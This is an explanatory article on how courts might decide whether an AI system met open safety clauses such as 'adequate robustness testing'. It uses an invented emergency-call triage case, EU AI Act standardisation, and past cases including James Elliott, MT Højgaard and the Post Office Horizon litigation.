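# Can courts decide whether an AI system met a technical safety standard?

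## How does a dispute over an AI safety standard reach a court?

Laws and contracts increasingly require companies to test AI systems for safety and to keep people in control of them. Many of these requirements use words that call for judgement, such as "adequate" or "meaningful", rather than a number. If the company that made a system and someone else disagree about whether it met such a requirement, and neither gives way, a court may have to decide. Courts have decided similar disputes about building materials, car emissions and ordinary software for decades. They have much less experience with AI, and standards bodies have not yet finished most of the technical documents that could define these words more precisely.

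The following dispute is invented. In 2029 a public hospital in an EU country buys a newly released AI tool that ranks emergency calls from 1 (send an ambulance at once) to 5 (no ambulance needed). The tool works from a live transcript of the call, and a nurse sees its ranking and can change it. Both the contract and the law require "adequate robustness testing" and "meaningful human oversight". One night a man with chest pain calls. The line is bad, so the transcript misses half of what he says, and the tool ranks his call 4. The nurse, who has about fifteen seconds for each call, accepts the ranking. The ambulance takes seventy minutes, and the man is dead when it arrives. The supplier had tested the tool on 40,000 recorded calls, nearly all of them with clear sound.

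Robustness here means a system's ability to keep working acceptably under stated disturbances, such as a poor phone line. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop the system. The quoted wording is invented, like the rest, but it is close to that of the EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The Act, a 2024 regulation, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and systems that people can "effectively" oversee. All of these are open clauses, meaning requirements that depend on a word of judgement and give no number.

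Lawyers and engineers use the word "standard" differently. A legal standard is a test that a court applies to conduct, such as reasonable care. A technical standard is a document, usually written by a standards body, that sets out how to build, test or manage a product or process. EU product law relies on both. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that since 1985 such laws have stated the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The open clauses are therefore deliberate, and the detail should come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. A company that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, this means public authorities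 have the burden of disproving compliance.

Before a product goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which is a check against its legal requirements. Sometimes the maker does this alone, and sometimes the law requires a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated for the job. The list of designations in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first major amendment of the AI Act, covers biometric systems and AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It has no entry for emergency calls as such, so a tool that only ranked them would need only the supplier's own assessment. The invented tool also counts as a medical device, so its supplier had to follow the procedure for medical devices and holds a notified body's certificate.

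Once the case is in court, the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence leaves a point undecided. Under the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard of proof in English-speaking countries, the court treats a fact as established if it is more likely than not to be true. German courts formally require the judge's full conviction, which is a higher standard. A question is justiciable if a court has the authority to decide it and a legal test to apply to the evidence.

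### Five routes to a judge

The man's family would probably bring an injury claim against the supplier, the hospital or both. In negligence, the judge must find that the defendant took less care than a reasonable supplier or hospital would have taken, and that this caused the death. Under product liability law, the family can win without proving carelessness if the tool was defective, which roughly means less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the defect caused the death. Neither claim depends directly on the phrase "adequate robustness testing", which matters mainly as evidence of what a careful supplier does or what a safe product needs. Causation could easily be harder to prove than carelessness or a defect. If an ambulance sent at once would still have arrived too late, the family would usually lose, however poor the testing was.

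Choosing whom to sue is also hard. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association, explains that the AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which puts the system on the market and has design and information duties, and the deployer, which uses the system and has operational duties. The supplier, as provider, will point to the fifteen seconds the hospital allowed its nurse, and the hospital, as deployer, will answer that the screen gave the nurse no reason to doubt the ranking.

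The hospital also has a contract claim against the supplier, which it can bring even if no one has died. The open clause is central to this claim because the judge must decide what the supplier promised and whether it delivered that. If the hospital stops paying, the supplier can also sue for its fee, and the hospital can argue in its defence that the testing was inadequate. But many commercial contracts send disputes to private arbitrators, and outsiders may then never learn how the clause was interpreted.

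The family or the hospital might sue the notified body for checking too little before issuing the certificate, and a supplier might sue it for refusing or withdrawing one. In either case, the judge must decide what checks the rules required and whether the body carried them out properly. This is a narrower question than whether the tool was robust, since a tool can be faulty despite a careful assessment or sound despite a careless one.

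Enforcement does not require an injured person. In the United States, a state attorney general would typically sue the company and have to prove to a court that it broke the law. European regulators more often decide first and go to court later. A national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, can find a breach and order the supplier to correct it. For some systems, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has that role. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the office's new powers to those of European competition regulators. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day an infringement continues. The invented tool would stay with the national authority, because the AI Office's exclusive powers do not extend to AI in products such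 as medical devices, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

An enforcement case can end without a court ruling. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Office can accept a company's commitments, make them binding and close the proceedings. The company might commit to changing its testing, for example, and no court would have to decide what the disputed clause of the standard required.

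If the regulator decides against the supplier, the supplier can sue the regulator. The judge then reviews whether the regulator had the power to make the decision, followed the right procedure and had evidence to support its findings. The judge does not usually decide afresh whether the testing was adequate. Fines from the AI Office are a partial exception, because the amending Regulation gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over them. The Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine on appeal.

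The same facts can lead to different results along these routes without any judge contradicting another. The hospital might win its contract claim because the tests left out bad phone lines, while the family loses on causation and the notified body shows that it did every check the rules required.

### Meaning, fact and sufficiency

To decide whether an AI system met a standard, a court has to determine separately what the clause means, what the system did, and whether that satisfied the clause.

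A clause that requires "adequate robustness testing" might call for tests under every condition the tool will meet in use, or only the likely ones. Adequacy might be measured against what other suppliers do, or against what was technically possible at the time. The burden of proof is little help with these questions of interpretation. A judge can find that a party has failed to prove a fact, but has to give the clause some meaning in order to decide the case.

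The evidence of what the system did comes from logs, test records and experts who can rerun the tool. It can show how many of the 40,000 test calls had poor sound and how the tool ranked them, which version was running that night, whether that version would give the same ranking again from the same transcript, and what the nurse saw on the screen. If the supplier has since overwritten the version that ranked the call, some of these points may stay undecided. The side with the burden of proof on those points then loses, unless the court holds the missing evidence against the supplier.

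Suppose the judge rules that the clause covers bad phone lines, and finds that 300 of the test calls had them and that the tool ranked 25 of those 300 too low. Someone still has to decide whether 300 calls were enough for a tool that affects who gets an ambulance first, and whether its supplier should have kept testing after seeing 25 errors, because more measurement can't answer those questions.

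Courts cannot always fully separate the questions of law, measurement and acceptable error. Judges sometimes say little more about "adequate" than that it depends on the circumstances, so the word's meaning becomes clear only when they rule on the facts. Separating the questions is still worth attempting, because an expert who testifies that the tool "was robust" answers all three at once, and the court cannot tell which answer the other side's expert disputes. The separation also affects appeals, at least in common-law countries, where higher courts freely reconsider the meaning of a clause but seldom disturb findings of fact.

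A good technical standard would help a court most in deciding what is sufficient. It could specify which disturbances to test, how many cases to use and what error rate to accept. A judge could then compare the test records with those requirements rather than with a vague term like "adequate".

### The law in December 2026

If the man had died in December 2026, the AI Act's duties on robustness and oversight would not yet have applied. His family would have had to rely on ordinary liability law, and the hospital on its contract.

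The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main duties, which concern high-risk systems such as tools for ranking emergency calls, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for drafts that do well in the enquiry, the stage at which national members and stakeholders comment. The two bodies may skip the final vote on such a draft and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but it seems to mean that a first edition could come before a judge with known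 objections to its wording unanswered.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, then postponed the duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation's recitals give the delayed standards as one reason. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after a decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and the Parliament refused and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore bind suppliers on those dates even if the standards are still missing, and a court might have to apply the open clauses without them.

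A supplier that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The word "significantly" is also open to interpretation, and will probably be contentious for software that its makers constantly retrain and update. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

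One harmonised standard now exists. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the June 2026 approval of EN 18286, on quality management systems. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, which gave it the presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering how an organisation that provides AI systems sets up and maintains its quality management. This makes it of limited use in the triage case, because a supplier could follow it and still sell a tool that fails on bad phone lines. The presumption also applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

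The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including robustness and human oversight, and the other nine were still waiting for one in October 2026:

- The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it.
- The draft on risk management went out for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027.
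- Robustness was also still at the drafting stage.

An expert witness could still cite ISO/IEC 24029, a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the series. A judge could treat it as evidence of good practice, but it carries no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. For general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products run, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026 and pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice.

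There is also some dispute about the drafting process. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for litigation because the standards may determine, in practice, what "appropriate" means.

Suppliers do not owe the Act's high-risk duties on robustness or oversight until December 2027, so no court can yet have found one in breach of them. Judges can already rule on similar words in a contract, and another part of the Act may reach the courts sooner. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for that purpose if such output is foreseeable and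 reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to a recital of the amending Regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood in the specific case. A judge who applied the recital would still have to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

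## Who decides what an ambiguous clause in a technical standard means?

Who decides depends on where the clause appears. If it is in a statute or regulation, its meaning is a question of law, which the judge decides. Expert witnesses may explain the technology, but they normally have no say in what the law means. A higher court's reading applies to everyone, as when the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "defeat device" in the rules on car emissions.

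If the clause is in a contract, the judge tries to work out what the parties agreed. English courts ask how a reasonable person who knew the background would have understood the words when the parties signed. Engineers can testify about words that have a special meaning in their trade. In the United States, a jury may have to decide what an ambiguous term meant. Whether a judge or a jury decides, the result binds only the parties.

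A voluntary standard isn't binding if neither the law nor the contract mentions it, but one side may cite it to show what competent engineers do. Expert witnesses then explain how people in the field understand the standard, and the judge or jury decides whom to believe. Sometimes the judge has to supply a definition, as an English judge did for "robust" in the litigation over the Post Office's accounting software.

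In the hypothetical hospital example, the phrase "adequate robustness testing" appears in both the law and the contract, and the same judge could read it differently in each. If the hospital had told the supplier before signing that many of its callers have poor mobile connections, that would help show what "adequate" means in the contract, but it would not change what the law requires of every supplier.

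### The stone under the youth centre

In 2004 a quarry company, Irish Asphalt, sold about €25,000 worth of crushed stone to a builder, James Elliott Construction, which laid it under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. After the building was finished in 2005, cracks appeared and grew until it was unusable. The builder spent €1.55 million on repairs and sued the quarry company. In *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt Ltd* (2014), the Supreme Court of Ireland explained that the stone contained an unstable form of pyrite, an iron mineral that can react with water and other minerals to form gypsum. Gypsum takes up much more space than pyrite, so the stone swelled and pushed the floors up.

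The trial lasted 56 days, nearly all of them spent on expert evidence about causation. Irish Asphalt argued at one point that the floors had not risen and that the building had sunk. The law firm William Fry reports in *Judgment Delivered in Pyrite Case* that the experts failed to agree on anything important. The judge still found that pyrite had probably caused the damage. He also thought it unreasonable to expect the builder to test the stone for pyrite, since the tests would have cost more than the stone.

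The contract required stone that met the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard for crushed stone and similar materials. Tests on stone dug out of the building showed that it failed the standard, particularly on sulphur. Irish Asphalt replied that a buyer could prove a breach only with the test methods named in the standard, applied when the stone was produced or supplied. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, in *Pyrite case referred to CJEU*, the company argued that the only admissible evidence therefore showed compliance. The Irish judges saw that, if this argument was right, every claim about a defective product would come down to whether the product had passed the approved tests on the day of sale.

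They rejected the argument as a matter of Irish law. They also upheld the finding that the stone was not of "merchantable quality". Irish law adds this open clause to most business sales, and it requires goods to be as fit for their usual purposes, and as durable, as a buyer can reasonably expect. But they were not sure that EU law allowed these conclusions, so they referred several questions to the Court of Justice.

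In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether it could interpret EN 13242, a voluntary standard written by CEN, a private body. It held that it could, because the standard "forms part of EU law". The Court relied mainly on the standard's legal effects. A product that meets the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, and member states must then let that product circulate freely. The Commission had also requested the standard, monitored the drafting and published the reference in the Official Journal. The Court therefore treated the standard as a measure that implements EU law, and such measures should mean the same thing in every member state. The Court could interpret the standard even though it was voluntary, because its power to interpret extends to non-binding acts.

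The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had wanted to go further and treat harmonised standards as acts of the EU institutions themselves (Volpato, 2017, *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*). The judges accepted that CEN is not an EU institution and relied on the link between the standard and the law it implements.

Irish Asphalt lost on the question of proof. The Court reasoned that the directive behind the standard was meant to remove barriers to trade and did not harmonise national rules of evidence in contract disputes. The Irish courts could therefore rely on other test methods and later tests, and they did not have to presume that stone meeting the standard was of merchantable quality.

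The same division of labour would probably apply if a contract required an AI system to meet a harmonised standard on robustness. A national judge could refer a question about the standard's meaning to the Court of Justice, and then decide from any convincing evidence whether the system complied. The hospital could rely on a rerun of the fatal call even if the standard did not mention such a test. The ruling did not settle what evidence a regulator would need to overturn the presumption of conformity, because the dispute was about a private contract.

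Cuccuru argues in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* that the ruling's rigid separation of technical standards from legal provisions may be too formalistic, given how people use standards in practice. Referring a question to the Court is also slow. The Irish request reached the Court in December 2014, and the Court answered it in October 2016. An AI supplier might replace its model several times in that period.

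The 2007 edition of EN 13242 added tests for pyrite, and nobody disputed that the 2004 stone would have failed them. So it can matter which edition a clause refers to. In the draft European standard on AI risk management, an undated reference to another document means the latest edition, including any amendments. A supplier's obligations could therefore change even if nobody altered the standard it had agreed to follow.

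### Who writes the AI standards, and who can read them

If harmonised standards are part of the law, people who have to follow them should be able to read them. But standards bodies hold copyright in them and usually sell them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. Advocate General Medina argued that such standards should be available free of charge, as KAN's *EU Advocate General calls for free availability of harmonised technical standards* reported. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, the Court of Justice ruled for the two organisations. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards' legal effects made them part of EU law.

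The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once the Official Journal has cited them. These now include EN 18286, the AI quality management standard, which was cited in October 2026. The Commission says it must refuse access to drafts, minutes and experts' contributions to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a court case, a lawyer who wants to know why a committee chose "appropriate" instead of a number would look for the earlier drafts, but might need a court order to see them.

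The drafters are also hard to identify. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, writes the AI standards, and national standards bodies appoint its experts. The committee's internal platform lists the body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer or clients. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies were overrepresented. The Commission had no official statistics of its own, but pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That is some evidence against the complaint, but a headcount cannot show who wrote most of the text, or whether an "independent" expert had a technology company as a client.

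Smaller interests do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and European consumer and trade union organisations also take part. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered as observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or draft. In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave their final comments, so fewer people choose the words that courts may later have to interpret.

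The Commission rejected a proposal to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee. Those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. This objection is reasonable, but without such rules, a supplier's employee may have helped write the clause that a court later uses to judge the supplier. If that employee testifies about what the committee meant, the judge should at least know who was paying them when the clause was written.

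### A standard with a wrong number in it

A clear clause can also contain a mistake. J101, an international standard for the design of offshore wind turbines, included a formula for the strength of the grouted joint between two steel tubes, one driven into the seabed and the other supporting the turbine. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, one value in the formula was wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who used it greatly overestimated the strength of the foundations. Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose* (2017) reports that the error was discovered in 2009, after joints slipped at the Egmond aan Zee wind farm off the Dutch coast.

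The contractor MT Højgaard had used J101, as its contract required, to design the foundations of E.ON's Robin Rigg wind farm off the British coast. Repairing them cost more than €26 million. The contractor had followed the standard with proper skill and care, but the contract also required the foundations to be fit for their purpose, and its technical requirements called for a lifetime of 20 years.

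The trial judge held the contractor liable, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision, calling the 20-year wording "too slender a thread" to support a warranty (Simmons & Simmons, *Fitness for purpose*). In August 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's ruling. Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that when a contract prescribes both a design method and a result that the method cannot deliver, courts will usually enforce the more demanding requirement and treat the other as a minimum. The contractor had agreed to deliver the result, so it carried the risk that the method was wrong.

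The Supreme Court did not decide exactly what the contractor had promised. The law firm CMS explains in *MT Højgaard* that the judges leaned towards a duty to design the foundations to last 20 years, rather than a guarantee that each one would. J101 allowed for a risk of failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On the narrower reading, the contractor would not have been in breach if a freak wave had destroyed a foundation, but the faulty formula put it in breach on either reading.

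The same thing could happen with an AI benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a method of scoring. Suppose the hospital's contract requires the supplier to test its tool on a named benchmark, and the tool to underrate no more than 1% of the most urgent calls in use. The benchmark's scoring program has a bug that counts only one in ten of these errors, so the tool scores 0.3% but underrates 3% of those calls in use. An English court that followed *MT Højgaard* would probably hold the supplier liable, even though the supplier ran the test correctly and had no reason to suspect the bug.

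If the supplier had promised only a score of 1% or better on the benchmark, it would have kept its promise, and the hospital would need another basis for its claim. Customers who want protection against bad benchmarks should ask suppliers to promise an error rate in use as well as a test score. Even then, one wrongly ranked call would not prove a breach, since the contract allows for some errors. The hospital would need enough calls to show that the true error rate was above 1%.

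### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Open clauses can work for a long time without a numerical threshold. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". An EU directive required employers to ensure safety in every aspect related to work, and allowed exceptions only in unusual or unforeseeable circumstances. The European Commission argued that the British phrase was too loose because it gave employers a further excuse when precautions were expensive.

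The Court of Justice dismissed *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), holding that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause fell short of what the directive did require. The Commission had complained that the clause was too lenient, not that it was too vague to apply. But the case is relevant to vague clauses too, because the Court assessed the clause in the light of how national courts had interpreted it.

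British courts have been interpreting the phrase "reasonably practicable" for decades. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when an unsupported section of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that the mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if that burden was far greater than the risk, a "gross disproportion" between the two. The Coal Board lost because it had objected to the cost of supporting every road in its mines but had not shown that supporting this one would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

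The employer won in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), in which a rare geological fault had brought down the roof of a gypsum mine. The House of Lords took into account that such falls were very unusual, and that extra supports would have been costly and given only partial protection. The two cases gave later judges a method and examples of both outcomes, but no number that other mines could use.

The 1974 Act also helped by putting the burden of proof on the accused employer, which has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This makes sense because the employer knows what the precautions would have cost and why it rejected them. An AI supplier similarly knows which tests it considered and left out.

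Courts could work out what "appropriate" robustness means in the same way, but they could not simply copy the British test. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and that requirement does not mention cost. A judge would have to decide whether a test that is possible but prohibitively expensive still counts as feasible. Enough cases may also take years to accumulate, especially if most contract disputes go to private arbitration.

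### Open clauses in a draft AI standard

The draft risk management standard prEN 18228, listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue, contains several phrases that could cause disputes in court, though the wording may still change.

The draft requires suppliers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A supplier could decide in advance that its tool may underrate 10% of urgent calls, record the limit and the reasons for it, and then meet that limit. This would probably comply if "objective" means only that someone else can check the figure. If it means that the limit must also be defensible to an outsider, a judge would have to decide whether 10% is defensible. The second reading seems more sensible for a safety standard, but it leaves the hardest decision to the court. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for text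 that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, so reviewers may object to this clause.

Suppliers must also take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft defines this as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", and a note adds that it embodies what people currently accept as good practice. Capability and accepted practice can differ. For example, simulating thousands of bad phone lines may be technically easy even if few suppliers do it, and a supplier would naturally rely on the note. The definition also does not settle whether the "given time" is the day of sale or the night of the call. This matters more for AI than for crushed stone, because good practice in AI can change within months.

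The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose nurses regularly accept the tool's ranking without reading the transcript. A hospital would call this foreseeable, since the nurses have fifteen seconds per call. The supplier might answer that it is not misuse, because the nurses are using the tool for its intended purpose. Someone also has to decide whether "foreseeable" means foreseeable to this supplier, which may have seen data from other hospitals, or to an ordinary supplier.

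The draft defines "real-world conditions testing" as testing in the intended context of use, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The supplier's 40,000 recordings came from real emergencies, but the supplier played them to the tool in an office, with no caller on the line and no nurse under pressure. On a natural reading, this was not real-world testing. The definition closely follows the one in the AI Act, but the drafters replaced some of the Act's words. If the difference mattered, the Act would prevail, since a standard cannot amend the law it supports.

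Even "risk" can cause confusion. In the draft, it means the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, understands the word in a fundamentally different way, which was one of its reasons for rejecting that standard as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement. Two experts relying on different documents could therefore give opposite, honest testimony about whether a supplier had assessed the "risk" of bad phone lines. The judge would need to establish which document each expert was using before deciding whether they disagreed about the tool.

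## How did an English court decide whether software was robust?

Horizon is the accounting and sales system that the Post Office introduced in its branches across Britain in 2000. Sub-postmasters ran branches under contract. If a branch had less cash and stock than Horizon recorded, the Post Office usually held its sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall. In *Bates v Post Office*, 584 current and former sub-postmasters argued that faults in Horizon had created many of these shortfalls. The Post Office blamed carelessness, error or dishonesty in the branches.

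The word "robust" came from the Post Office's own public defence of Horizon, not from a statute or a contract. For years it had told critics that no computer system is perfect but that Horizon was robust. In March 2018 the two sides' lawyers agreed a list of 15 questions about the system. The third was to what extent Horizon was "robust" and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches". This was a question of fact, so a finding that Horizon was not robust would not by itself put the Post Office in breach of any legal obligation. Mr Justice Fraser answered it in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), after a trial that ran from March to July that year.

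### Settling the definition

The lawyers had agreed on the wording of the question without agreeing on what it meant. During closing speeches, the judge asked each side to define robustness. The claimants said the word was "difficult to define" except through the rest of the question, which made a robust system one that was extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. They also suggested that the Post Office used the word more for public relations than as a performance standard. The Post Office asked for more time and answered after the trial ended that the meaning was "a matter for expert opinion".

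Fraser did not accept that the meaning of words was a matter for expert opinion, since the two expert witnesses were experts in IT, not language. But he thought their views on what "robustness" means in IT were arguably worth considering, because they had applied the term in their own work.

Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, defined robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions". By his definition, a robust system would perform correctly in any scenario, even after invalid inputs, and would handle errors effectively. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, called this definition inadequate. He considered a system robust only against particular risks, such as hardware failures, power cuts, user errors or fraud. He thought the assessment should ask how many of these risks the system is robust against and how much of each risk remains.

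The judge emailed the Post Office to ask whether it accepted Coyne's definition. On 18 July, more than two weeks after the last hearing, the Post Office indicated that it did, although its own expert had rejected that definition. It also offered another definition, based on how well a system manages the risks of imperfections and their consequences.

Fraser decided that the experts' definitions were not materially different. He rejected the claimants' version because a low chance of shortfalls is a result of robustness, not its meaning, and he found it rather circular to define "robust" as "robust against" something. He combined Coyne's opening words with the Post Office's to define robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. Under his definition, robustness does not mean perfection, but depends on how effectively the system manages the risks of its inevitable imperfections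 and their consequences. He denied that defining the word was "judicial pedantry", since so much of the dispute depended on it.

The definition sets no threshold for how effectively risk must be managed. The second half of the agreed question was more helpful, because "extremely unlikely" at least describes a probability.

The judge also settled the definition only after both experts had written their reports and testified. This did no harm, because he found that both had understood the word correctly. But in the hospital dispute, the two experts could test the triage tool against different definitions. If the judge chose between those definitions after the trial, one side might discover that it had measured the wrong thing.

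What counted as part of Horizon caused more trouble than the definition of "robust". The agreed list described the system as hardware, software, communications equipment and data centres. When the Post Office found an error in a branch's accounts, it could correct the figures by issuing a "transaction correction". Worden counted these corrections, and the sub-postmasters' own checks, among the countermeasures that limited the effect of bugs. The judge excluded them because they were human processes outside the agreed description. Worden admitted that his opinion would have been rather different without this wider approach. An AI supplier could similarly argue that its triage tool is robust because a nurse catches its mistakes. A contract that requires a "robust" tool should therefore specify whether the nurse's checks count as part of the tool.

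### Two ways of looking for faults

Worden worked from the top down. He studied Horizon's design and overall reliability, then used statistics to assess whether bugs could explain the claimants' losses. The claimants alleged about £18.7 million in shortfalls, an average of £32,000 each. Worden concluded that bugs had not caused these shortfalls. The Post Office's barrister similarly suggested to Coyne that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a branch loss because of Horizon.

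Fraser held that the statistical exercise was "of no evidential value". It relied heavily on assumptions that he considered invalid or conceptually flawed, and it answered the wrong question. Under the agreed list of issues, the court had to decide whether bugs had the potential to cause shortfalls in branch accounts generally. Later trials would decide whether they had caused these claimants' losses. Worden saw little difference between the two questions, and said that if a bug never causes a discrepancy, then "in some sense" it never had the potential to.

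Worden's way of counting also made the bugs look less important. He disregarded any effect on a branch's accounts that the Post Office later corrected, even if the correction took months. The judge gave the example of a bug that creates a false loss of £999.99. Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, traces it after a few weeks, and the Post Office then corrects the accounts. Worden would have counted this bug as having no impact on the accounts.

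The claimants had also argued in their written case that even the small chance of error the Post Office admitted could produce the losses they described. To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and a fault spoils one set of accounts in every 10,000. That makes 12 wrong sets of accounts a year and about 200 over 17 years, and the people who run the affected branches are the most likely to sue. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence against the people who end up in court. Likewise, the triage supplier's average over 40,000 mostly clear calls is weak evidence in a case about a call on a bad line.

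Coyne began with individual faults. Fujitsu kept incident records, called PEAKs, and a log of known errors. Coyne and his team examined about 7,500 of these documents, almost ten times as many as Worden. In one from February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that a problem had been "around for years". In others, engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen a fault happen and ruled out user error, but Fujitsu still blamed the user. The judge thought these records especially reliable because the staff who wrote them were not preparing for a trial.

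By the end, the experts agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies. Coyne gave the higher figure but reduced it to 21 during cross-examination. The judge did not criticise him for this. The judge was more critical of Worden, who had accepted Fujitsu's account that its staff could not secretly alter branch accounts, and who did not clearly correct his opinion after Fujitsu's witnesses conceded that staff could.

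The sub-postmasters' evidence supported the same conclusion. The Post Office had trusted one of them, Mr Latif, to train others. He testified that £2,000 disappeared from Horizon when he transferred it between two terminals. The Post Office replied, in effect, that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. The judge described this general approach as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

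### The findings for each version

Horizon changed a great deal over the years, so the judge answered separately for each version.

| Version | Period | Was it robust? | Was it extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000 to 2010 | "Not remotely robust" | No, there was a material risk |
| Horizon Online (HNG-X) | 2010 to February 2017 | Slightly more robust than Legacy Horizon, but its robustness was "questionable" | No, there was a material risk |
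| Horizon Online (HNG-A) | From February 2017 | Relatively robust, as both experts agreed | No direct answer, but bugs had affected accounts only in isolated instances |

The Post Office could not use the latest version of Horizon to defend the earlier ones. Horizon had become more robust partly because the Post Office discovered bugs in live use and applied fixes.

The judge never put a number on the risk. For most of Horizon's life, there were no figures for how often bugs had affected branch accounts, and he considered Fujitsu's codes for classifying closed incidents unreliable. He held that the agreed questions did not require precise mathematical answers. He did not need a number because the evidence was so far from "extremely unlikely". If Horizon had had two or three minor bugs in a decade, he would have had to decide what counted as "extremely unlikely", and he could not have settled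 that from his definition or the agreed list.

The two sides' combined costs had reached about £27 million when Fraser gave judgment, well above the £18.7 million claimed. The Post Office's share had passed £13.9 million by June 2019. These sums also covered an earlier trial about the sub-postmasters' contracts and the Post Office's failed attempt to have the judge removed. Litigation funding made the case possible for the claimants. The family of one man who died after an emergency call could not easily get a similar investigation unless many other families joined them.

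### Convictions under a presumption of reliability

Criminal courts had dealt with Horizon evidence long before this trial, with much worse results. They convicted hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters, as a Ministry of Justice press release (2025) acknowledged. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) gives a reported total of more than 900 convictions.

These courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as a common law rule. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section that year on the advice of the Law Commission, and the older presumption returned.

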